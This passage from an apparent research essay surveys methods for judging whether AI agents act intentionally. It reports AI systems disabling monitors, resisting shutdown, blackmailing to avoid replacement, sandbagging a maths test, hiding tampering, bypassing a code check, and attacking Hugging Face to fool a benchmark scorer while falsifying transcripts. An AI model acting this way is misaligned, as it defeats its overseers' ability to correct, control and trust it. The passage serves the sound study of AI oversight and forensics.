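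The observer also has to choose which alternatives to compare the action with. In another of their examples, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to this person, either rescue subtracts 1 for effort, and saving Tom and Jim would ruin a pair of shoes worth 10.5. The person saves George, which totals 9, while saving Tom and Jim would total 8.5. The person's only intention is to save George if the observer compares this choice with doing nothing, but also includes protecting the shoes if the observer compares it with saving Tom and Jim. For an AI agent, the alternatives should probably include asking the user first, since an observer who leaves that out may miss what the agent gained by not asking.

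### Ward and colleagues' two definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined when an agent intends a particular result, and required that no other possible result be better for the agent. Ward and colleagues show the problem with this requirement using a recommender system whose goal is to keep its user watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which the system can't influence but which gives it its highest reward. Under the older definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep, when it should be only in the cases where the user is awake.

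Ward and colleagues therefore specify the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set Y for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have left it in the circumstances W].

- π̂ is another policy the agent could have followed.
- U is the agent's total utility, and E is its expected value according to the agent's own causal model.
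- W lists, for each outcome in Y, the circumstances in which the guarantee applies.

Y and every list in W must be minimal. This excludes the user's falling asleep, because guaranteeing that the user watches changes nothing when the user would be "watching" anyway.

This is the *subjective* definition, since it depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it believes it can't influence.

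Steps towards a goal also count as intended. If a robot must resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if nothing could switch it off. Observers who worry about AI agents resisting oversight will want to detect this intent even if the agent doesn't dislike oversight itself.

But observers can rarely see an AI system's beliefs or its utility function. Ward and colleagues' *behavioural* definition avoids both by asking whether the agent changes its policy when someone fixes the outcomes in the real environment. If Γ(M) is the policy the agent adopts in environment M, it behaviourally intends the outcomes in a minimal set Y when

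Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as the agent's policy would have left it).

Their Theorem 14 states when the two definitions agree. It uses one causal model for both the agent's beliefs and the environment, so the agent must understand its situation correctly. It also makes two assumptions about how the agent chooses:

- The agent adopts an optimal policy after every change to the environment.
- It prefers π to the alternative π̂ only if π is strictly better. If the two are equally good, it goes with π̂.

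The proof starts from the fact that fixing outcomes as π would have left them does not change the value of π. If the agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must now be at least as good as π, which is the subjective condition. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes π̂ strictly better than π, an optimal agent must switch. If it only makes π̂ as good as π, the second assumption is needed to guarantee the switch.

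### Running the test on the monitor

Switching the monitor off is worth 4w + m more to the agent than leaving it on, where w is the value of a saved minute and m is the value of being unmonitored. Holding one outcome constant at a time lets the observer separate 4w from m.

For a *time test*, the observer could move the monitor to another machine so that the job takes 6 minutes whether the monitor is on or off. Switching the monitor off then gains the agent only m. An agent that meets the theorem's assumptions will switch it off only if m is positive, which violates the safety constraint m ≤ 0.

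In a *monitor test*, someone else shuts the monitor down, and the agent chooses between a setting that takes 6 minutes and one that takes 10. The faster setting gains the agent 4w, so if the agent stops choosing it, its reason for choosing it before was to be unmonitored. The table shows what four agents would do.

| Agent | Time test: does it switch off? | Monitor test: does it take the faster setting? | Both outcomes fixed: does it still act? |
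| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a hurry (w = 1, m = 0) | No | Yes | No |
| Escaping the monitor (w = 0, m = 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Prefers the monitor on, but wants speed more (w = 1, m = −3) | No | Yes | No |
| Wants both (w = 1, m = 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

The last agent resembles Louis when he wants both deaths, because only fixing both outcomes stops it. If an agent keeps killing the monitor process even when both are fixed, it must have another reason, such as obeying an instruction, or no reason. A trained habit of killing background processes would produce this behavior.

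The monitor test works only if the slow setting stays slow. If someone turned the monitor off and the job then took 6 minutes whatever the agent did, the agent in a hurry would have nothing left to do, so it would count as intending the monitor to be off as a means of saving time. So would the agent that prefers the monitor on. Finding that an agent intended to disable its monitor doesn't show that it values being unmonitored, and only the time test shows whether it does.

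Ties are a practical difficulty. In the time test, the agent in a hurry is indifferent, and it leaves the monitor on only because of the theorem's second assumption. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handled ties by charging a small cost for departing from the default action. A noisily rational agent has no such rule. Suppose each of the first three agents originally switches the monitor off in 80 percent of runs. In the time test, the one escaping the monitor would still do so in 80 percent of runs and the one in a hurry in 50 percent, which are hard to tell apart in ten runs. (The agent that prefers the monitor on would do it in fewer than 2 percent.)

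The observer could widen the gap by making the job take four minutes longer with the monitor off. The agent in a hurry would then switch it off in only 20 percent of runs, while the agent escaping the monitor would still do so in 80 percent. However, the agent that wants both to save time and to escape the monitor would usually leave it on, so a harsher test gives fewer false alarms but misses weaker desires to be unmonitored.

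### Tests on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course for a nearby coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

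They then tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt to make some outcome certain and checking whether the meaning of the model's answer changed.

| Situation | Outcome fixed | Change in GPT-4's answer | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already coming | From "call for help, don't treat yourself" to advising aspirin | It intended the user to get medical help |
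| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user has already said it | It stops hinting at the fruit | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same task | The user has said "apple" | It goes on hinting at a banana | It didn't intend the user to say "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey" | The user has said "monkey" | It moves on to getting "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |

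The "apple" case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of a fruit. But these are single exchanges with a chatbot, not repeated trials, and Ward and colleagues call them demonstrations. They acknowledge that a model's answers can depend on small details of wording. They also didn't check every smaller set of outcomes, which the definition requires, because that isn't feasible.

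### Judging a single event

After an accident, an investigator may have one event to explain and no way of repeating it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a method that needs the agent's policy and a model of its environment. At each moment before the event, the program calculates three probabilities that the event will happen: P under the agent's own policy, P_max under the policy most likely to cause it, and P_min under the policy least likely to. Two measures follow:

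intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min.

For example, if the agent could raise the probability of a collision to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, and its own policy gives 0.7, the scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. A high quotient means the agent acted much as it would have if it had been trying to cause the event. The scope of agency measures how much its choices could change the event's probability. Over a sequence of moments, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

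In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, the investigators count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. To keep the comparison fair, they leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

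In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency only 0.18. Almost any driver might have hit the pedestrian, so the result was inconclusive. The method then generated similar scenarios, five at a time, in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian more or less cautious, or the truck absent. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency rose to 0.50. Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that there was evidence the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

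They compared this car with two others in the same accident:

| Car | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car above | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Second car | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third car | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

(The figures for the car above differ slightly from the earlier ones, which are averages over five runs of the method.) The three cars were hard to tell apart in the original accident, but a single scenario that gave them more control could distinguish them.

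The quotient measures how well an agent's behaviour served an outcome, but doesn't show that the outcome was the agent's reason for acting. If an agent always switches off a monitor that slows its jobs, the quotient for "monitor off" is 1 whether the agent is in a hurry or escaping the monitor. Adding jobs that the monitor doesn't slow would separate the two cases, because an agent in a hurry would score 0 on those jobs and one escaping the monitor would still score 1. But with equal numbers of both kinds of job, the agent in a hurry would average 0.5, which the method reports as inconclusive. An investigator should therefore check which scenarios raise or lower the score, as well as the average.

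### What the law counts as intended

Courts have long had to decide what a defendant intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American criminal law to define intent for software. An agent *directly intends* a result if it meets four conditions:

- *Free agency*: it could have done something else.
- *Knowledge*: it can observe or infer the result.
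- *Foreseeable causality*: by its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
- *Aim*: it wants the result, or some alternative action would, by its own estimate, have been less likely to cause it.

A result can be directly intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still directly intends to kill if he hits. The result also doesn't have to be desirable in itself, because any step necessary for an intended result is directly intended too. In one English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

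An agent has *oblique intent* for a side effect if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that its action, or success in its aim, will also cause the side effect. The standard example is a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance and knows that everyone on board will die. Ashton adds that if the bomb has only a 10 percent chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely when the bomber plants it but almost certain if the plan succeeds, so the bomber still obliquely intends them. Only the bomber's own estimate matters, so this holds even if the police sold the bomber a fake.

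*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) uses the same case to show where the law differs from counterfactual definitions. The bomber would still plant the bomb if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so the bomber did not directly intend murder under either Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition or Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Ashton therefore adds oblique intent to both.

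The alternative clause in Ashton's definition of aim is harder to accept. Read literally, it implies that the bomber directly intended the passengers' deaths, because not planting the bomb would have been less likely to kill them. That would make the separate category unnecessary. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer purpose when they can't observe a defendant's thoughts, but it blurs the distinction that the counterfactual test makes clear.

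An observer who relied on the counterfactual test alone could clear an AI agent that knowingly caused harm. Oblique intent covers such cases. Suppose again that the user needed the monitor's record for an audit. An agent that switched the monitor off to save four minutes would have done so even if the record were certain to be lost anyway, so by the counterfactual test it didn't intend the loss. But if the agent was almost certain that switching the monitor off would mean losing the record, it obliquely intended the loss. Misalignment, in the sense of knowingly going against the user's intent, requires this kind of knowledge but not a wish to do harm.

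### Whether adapting is enough for intent

Almost anything that responds to its surroundings meets the behavioural definition. A thermostat stops heating when someone lights a fire in the room, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They reply that it becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, and that it coincides with the subjective definition for an optimal agent. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough, since it adapts to new prompts across many kinds of task, but they say it is unclear how far language models use a causal model optimally.

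This reply brings back charity about competence, although the counterfactual test needs no presumption of good will or preference for simple goals.

The observer also needs a causal model of the situation that matches the agent's, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues list as a limit of their method. They hope realistic simulators will provide better models of the environment, but these don't show what the agent believes about it, so the researchers claim only "incomplete evidence" of intent. They align their approach with philosophers who think an observer must bring in outside assumptions through a principle of charity.

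In one of Ward and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, a mismatch gives a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how.

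Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named C-4, like the driver who didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think teaching the user would be unintentional in the first case and might be intentional in the second.

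An observer could add a control request that names C-4 without saying what the user knows. If GPT-4 refuses that request too, naming the explosive was enough to make it refuse, so the refusal gives no reason to think it wanted the user to learn the recipe. But GPT-4 would refuse the control request whether it had originally failed to recognise the text or had recognised it and translated it anyway, so the control can't show whether the original translation was a mistake.

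## The view that a mistake should be presumed until tests rule it out

People who investigate language models often can't tell whether a model acted knowingly or made a mistake, as with GPT-4 and the explosives recipe. Some of them therefore treat a harmful act as evidence of a bad aim only after they have tested the innocent explanations and ruled them out.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about such investigations, explains why the answer matters in practice. Suppose a company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. But a model that wanted to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protection. In the monitor example,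 the filter is enough if the agent values only saved minutes (w), but not if it values being unmonitored (m > 0).

The essay calls this work *model forensics*. The investigation is supposed to be neutral, and it may clear the model or build a case against it. But the essay also holds that a reasonable observer starts out sceptical of bad intent, and is prepared to conclude that the model is misaligned only after seeing a good deal of evidence.

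### Harmful acts with innocent explanations

The scepticism comes from experience. The essay lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister but had a less worrying explanation on closer inspection. Five are below.

| What the model did | What investigators found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted false, defamatory claims about its developer, Anthropic, in the real ones | It took the planted text for a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model through the text it reads, which training had taught it to ignore |
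| Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool | The tool didn't work, and the behaviour stopped once the instructions covered that possibility |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test | It often read a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to do badly |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to its practice questions into a prompt it was supposed to improve | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this |
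| Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks by aggressive methods that its user wouldn't endorse | Its drive to achieve the user's goals outweighed the riskiness of its actions |

These cases were selected to make a point, so they don't show how often a harmful act turns out to be innocent. They also aren't all mistakes. If Claude Mythos Preview knew that its user would object and went ahead anyway, it was misaligned by the essay's definition, even if it meant to help. In Kimi's case, writing a note after each turn may have improved the model's judgement, but it may also have reminded the model that someone could read the notes.

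### Reading first, then changing the situation

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated several cases of this kind with a two-step method. The investigator reads the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then tests them by changing the prompt or the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Model Incrimination* applies the same method to six environments. It uses the chain of thought mainly as a source of hypotheses, because a chain of thought isn't always faithful. Nobody knows the true reason for the model's behaviour, so the investigators look for agreement between independent experiments.

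In one environment, Singh and colleagues asked a model to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, added this information to the email in 65 percent of runs, and the researchers counted this as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance with mundane content, the model never did this, so something about the surveillance caused the behaviour.

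The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, harm to investors and the lack of human supervision. The researchers changed the files and instructions to test each of these:

| Change | Runs with whistleblowing |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The instructions no longer mention an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
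| The review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| The review says that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the main reasons removed together | About 3% |

Ethical concern had by far the largest effect, but it wasn't the only reason for whistleblowing. Changing only the company's country seemed to make little difference. But after the researchers removed most of the other reasons, including a hint that the company had misrepresented its business, moving the company to Sweden cut whistleblowing from 19 to 3 percent. An investigator who tests reasons one at a time can therefore wrongly dismiss a real one, as with Louis and the two deaths he intended.

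Singh and colleagues also changed the recipient of the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of emails to the board and 65 percent of those to new investors, but only 29 percent of those to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. They conclude that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about ethics, since a model motivated by objections to the surveillance itself should have been at least as willing to tell a regulator. But changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and a model might leave the surveillance out of an email to landlords because it seems irrelevant. The researchers describe this as a general weakness of the method, since it can be hard to know exactly what a change to the situation affects.

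The model's explanations would have misled the researchers. When it had to justify its edits, its justifications mentioned investor protection in every whistleblowing run, the law in 97 percent and ethics in only 84 percent. It put human rights first only when the researchers made it rank its reasons.

Another of their cases shows how an investigator can rule out a misunderstanding. DeepSeek R1 took a simple maths test and found a note in which an earlier copy of itself said it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers then asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, the model said no in 46.9 percent of runs. It might not have thought the question covered the note, so they tried a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. The model hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs,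 so it had understood the question.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model deceived to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour, although opposition to autonomous weapons had looked like the obvious motive. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead of an earlier copy of the model, the deception rate fell to 7.4 percent, even though the scenario still involved the weapons. The model expressed doubts about the note about equally often in both versions, so it wasn't simply trusting itself more. This motive is strange and perhaps less alarming, but it doesn't make the false answer a mistake.

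### A shortcut without a verdict

The method can also establish that an act was intentional without settling whether the model was misaligned. The warning-shot essay describes a case in which investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit (save) its changes. The library already contained many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

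The investigators first asked whether Kimi was avoiding work. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and its rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi was disposed to avoid effort.

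A lazy model might still believe that its user wouldn't mind the shortcut. To test whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove, the investigators let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would find it. A model trying to hide the shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after taking it than after fixing the errors, but Kimi did not.

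This result is hard to interpret. The model may have suspected a test, or it may not have understood what the choice of review meant. It may also have been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. How far the result should clear the model depends on how likely a guilty model would have been to give itself away. Call that probability q, and suppose for simplicity that an innocent model never would. Seeing no cover-up then gives

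odds of misalignment afterwards = odds before × (1 − q).

The effect of a clean test result depends on q, the chance that the tests would reveal a misaligned motive if the model had one. If the odds of such a motive start even and q is 0.9, they fall to 1 to 10. If q is only 0.2, because the model would usually notice the test or not bother to hide anything, they fall only to 4 to 5. Nobody knows q for Kimi, which is why the investigators report no substantial evidence of misalignment and add that they could easily be wrong. An observer who presumes a mistake will treat the case as closed for now, but that conclusion rests mostly on the presumption.

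Investigators could estimate q by running their tests on models whose intent they already know. The essay suggests building two models that do the same harmful thing, one knowingly and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigation incriminates only the first. It reports a rough version of this experiment with a payment task. One model had instructions to send money to an address that differed by one letter from a friend's. The other sent money to the same wrong address because someone had edited its records to list that address as the friend's.

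### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known dispute about this approach concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Both sides agree on much of what the models did. Palisade gave them a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

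Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report all of Palisade's experiments, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Rates varied widely between models and with the wording of the prompt. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to. They were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model, than when it came from the user.

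In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a modified version of Palisade's early experiments to look for the cause. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions and counted how often it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning | 7% |
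| The user says that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The team counted any action other than complying as a failure, including trying to hand in answers early or save work, so the 93 percent failure rate in the first row doesn't necessarily mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in all those runs. In the second condition, a few of the failures were attempts to disable or rename the shutdown script. In every failure there, the model's reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress, and in 89 percent of them its reasoning also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

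The team concluded that the conflict between two instructions had caused the resistance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs of each. On this reading, the experiments show a risk of accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but provide little evidence that the models value their own survival.

The last condition is a version of the counterfactual test. It guarantees that the task will be finished, to test whether the model still resists being turned off. Gemini didn't resist, so it had intended to stay on as a means of finishing its task, like Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot.

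Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind's team tried those prompts in its environment and confirmed that they worked less well than its own, which it takes as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. But one prompt's success on three models can't explain why a model resisted 97 percent of the time under a different explicit prohibition. That model may have treated the prohibition as part of a puzzle, but it had much less reason than Gemini to be unsure what its user wanted.

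The evidence about survival is also mixed. In early tests, Palisade's researchers warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose in every model tested, though the researchers suspected that the models recognised the situation as fictional. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect, but the team had already told the model that shutdown took priority. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. This rules out a drive for survival strong enough to override that instruction regularly but not, as the team acknowledges, a mild preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions.

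Commenters on the post objected that the team had answered the wrong question. They argued that staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are many other things people don't want AI systems to do. In their view, a model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish a maths task is already reasoning in the dangerous way, whether or not survival is one of its goals. A clear instruction stops it only because it currently prioritizes obeying over finishing, and nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One commenter also doubted that the original instruction was ambiguous, arguing that a person told to complete a maths quiz, but to let anyone who came for their pen take it, wouldn't hide the pen.

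One investigator replied that it matters whether the goal comes from the prompt, because a model that obeys user-set limits over its task is much easier to manage than one with lasting goals of its own. The commenter who had raised the main objection answered that this makes little difference to the risk, because a model could conclude in each new session that staying on serves its current goal. Another investigator compared the experiment to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle.

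The two sides are judging Gemini's behaviour against different safety constraints. The behaviour is consistent with a rule that an agent must not value survival for its own sake, but it violates a rule that an agent must never resist shutdown, even if Gemini's motive was innocent.

### Blackmail and the meaning of a low rate

A similar reinterpretation followed Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (2025), in which models in simulated companies blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. According to the warning-shot essay, Hopman and colleagues later removed a line from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. The essay also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect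 on whether it blackmailed anyone.

So the original rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave without a push in that direction. But the line didn't mention blackmail, and removing it didn't stop the behaviour. The result also doesn't suggest that the model failed to realise that blackmail is harmful, so "mistake" is the wrong word for the blackmail that continued without the line. Anthropic also found that the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested, which counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a fiction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four further failures in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

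A low rate of harmful actions can be as misleading as a high one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied conflicts in which a model has to do something harmful or lose a goal it has been given. It combined 14 goals with 18 harms and tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the resulting 252 conflicts. When the model had to choose with a single word, the goal's importance and the harm's severity together explained over half of the variation in its answers on conflicts the researchers had held back.

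They then presented 94 of these conflicts in more realistic ways and split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

rate of harm = share of runs that settle the conflict × share of those that settle it harmfully.

| How the researchers presented the conflict | Rate of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Short scenario, answered in free text | 48% |
| Same scenario, answered by choosing a tool | 74% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the harmful option stated | 45% |
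| Same mailbox, but the model must work out the option | 25% |
| Same mailbox, but the model must also find the facts | 3% |

The harm rate in the last row is low partly because in 84 percent of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, often a sign that it never reached the choice. Of the runs in which it did one or the other, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable agent that found the relevant messages might therefore do harm far more often. An investigator who presumes innocence should check that a model with a clean record has faced the choice. These figures come from one fairly old model, and a language model sorted the runs (a human check of 30 mailbox runs agreed with it on 25).

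### Human-like readings and the case for caution

Some researchers think the problem starts earlier, with the words used to describe behaviour. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a critique by Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compared studies of scheming AI with 1970s research on whether primates could learn language. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to their subjects and described them in mental terms without justification.

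Gupta and colleagues want researchers to match their claims to one of three kinds of evidence, though they don't want to ban words such as "deception". *Behavioural* evidence shows what a model does and how often. *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and requires experiments that rule out other explanations. A claim about intent needs causal-mechanistic evidence. Gupta and colleagues argue that experiments on shutdown resistance established the behaviour but not whether it came from self-preservation, unclear instructions or an incentive to finish the task.

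The way researchers measure misalignment can easily produce the appearance of it. In research on *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, another model usually grades the answers. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in different ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and the grader classed 5.88 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned.

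One objection is that waiting for proof can be disastrous. Companies and governments delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels by asking for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and outside evaluation. A company can restrict a model while admitting that it doesn't know why the model acted as it did. This answers the objection as long as people apply the presumption of a mistake only to their conclusions and don't use it as a reason to do nothing.

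A capable agent could also exploit the presumption. The warning-shot essay predicts that a competent misaligned model would act mainly where it has a plausible excuse, so that each incident, taken alone, looks like a mistake. It suggests looking for patterns across many incidents. If a model's supposed errors become more common when oversight is weak or when the model stands to gain, incompetence is a poor explanation. Patterns can also count in the model's favour. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles despite prompts telling it not to, but it mostly stopped when playing against a person. The essay says that continued cheating there would have been more worrying.

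### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to explain a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of the agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, had carried it out. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

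Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although an obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

What the agents already knew supports this conclusion. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and many were confident of this, so a legitimate solution was no use to them. Days before the attack, they had also worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained by cheating, so they still needed a way past that check. After the attack revealed little about the scorer, activity directed at Hugging Face dropped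 sharply, though many of the agents' runs had also ended by then.

The belief behind the attack was false, because OpenAI had apparently never built the check. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. If that reasoning is a fair guide to what they knew, the attack was not a mistake in the relevant sense, and the presumption fails. The agents joined in because they thought the attack would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly took part. Their motive was still narrower than hostility to people. In the cases the researchers saw, agents that wanted to falsify their own transcripts always said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, never a human.

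Wijk and colleagues present these findings cautiously, saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer and calling their answers to the questions agreed with OpenAI preliminary. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. Missing records are a problem for other such investigations too. When Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems, it found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

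According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigations should go further and establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. It acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

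## Whether actions alone can separate bad aims from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if one observer presumes an agent is competent and another presumes it made a mistake, the agent's actions alone can't settle their disagreement, however many they see. The proof imagines an observer who understands the environment perfectly and knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. This observer can already predict every action, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, and nothing in the policy shows where to split it.

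### The theorem

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for any R.

The theorem's converse is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must do so for some reward function. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

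Bayes' rule doesn't help. To update on an agent's behaviour, the observer needs the probability of that behaviour given a reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

The observer cannot calculate this without supplying P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this requirement to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

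Observing the agent in new environments doesn't help either if its planner is unknown. The agent's behaviour there is just more of its policy, so the same proof applies. Amin and Singh's observer could move the walls of a maze to find out what else the agent wanted, but only because the observer knew the agent would take the best route.

### Three readings that always fit

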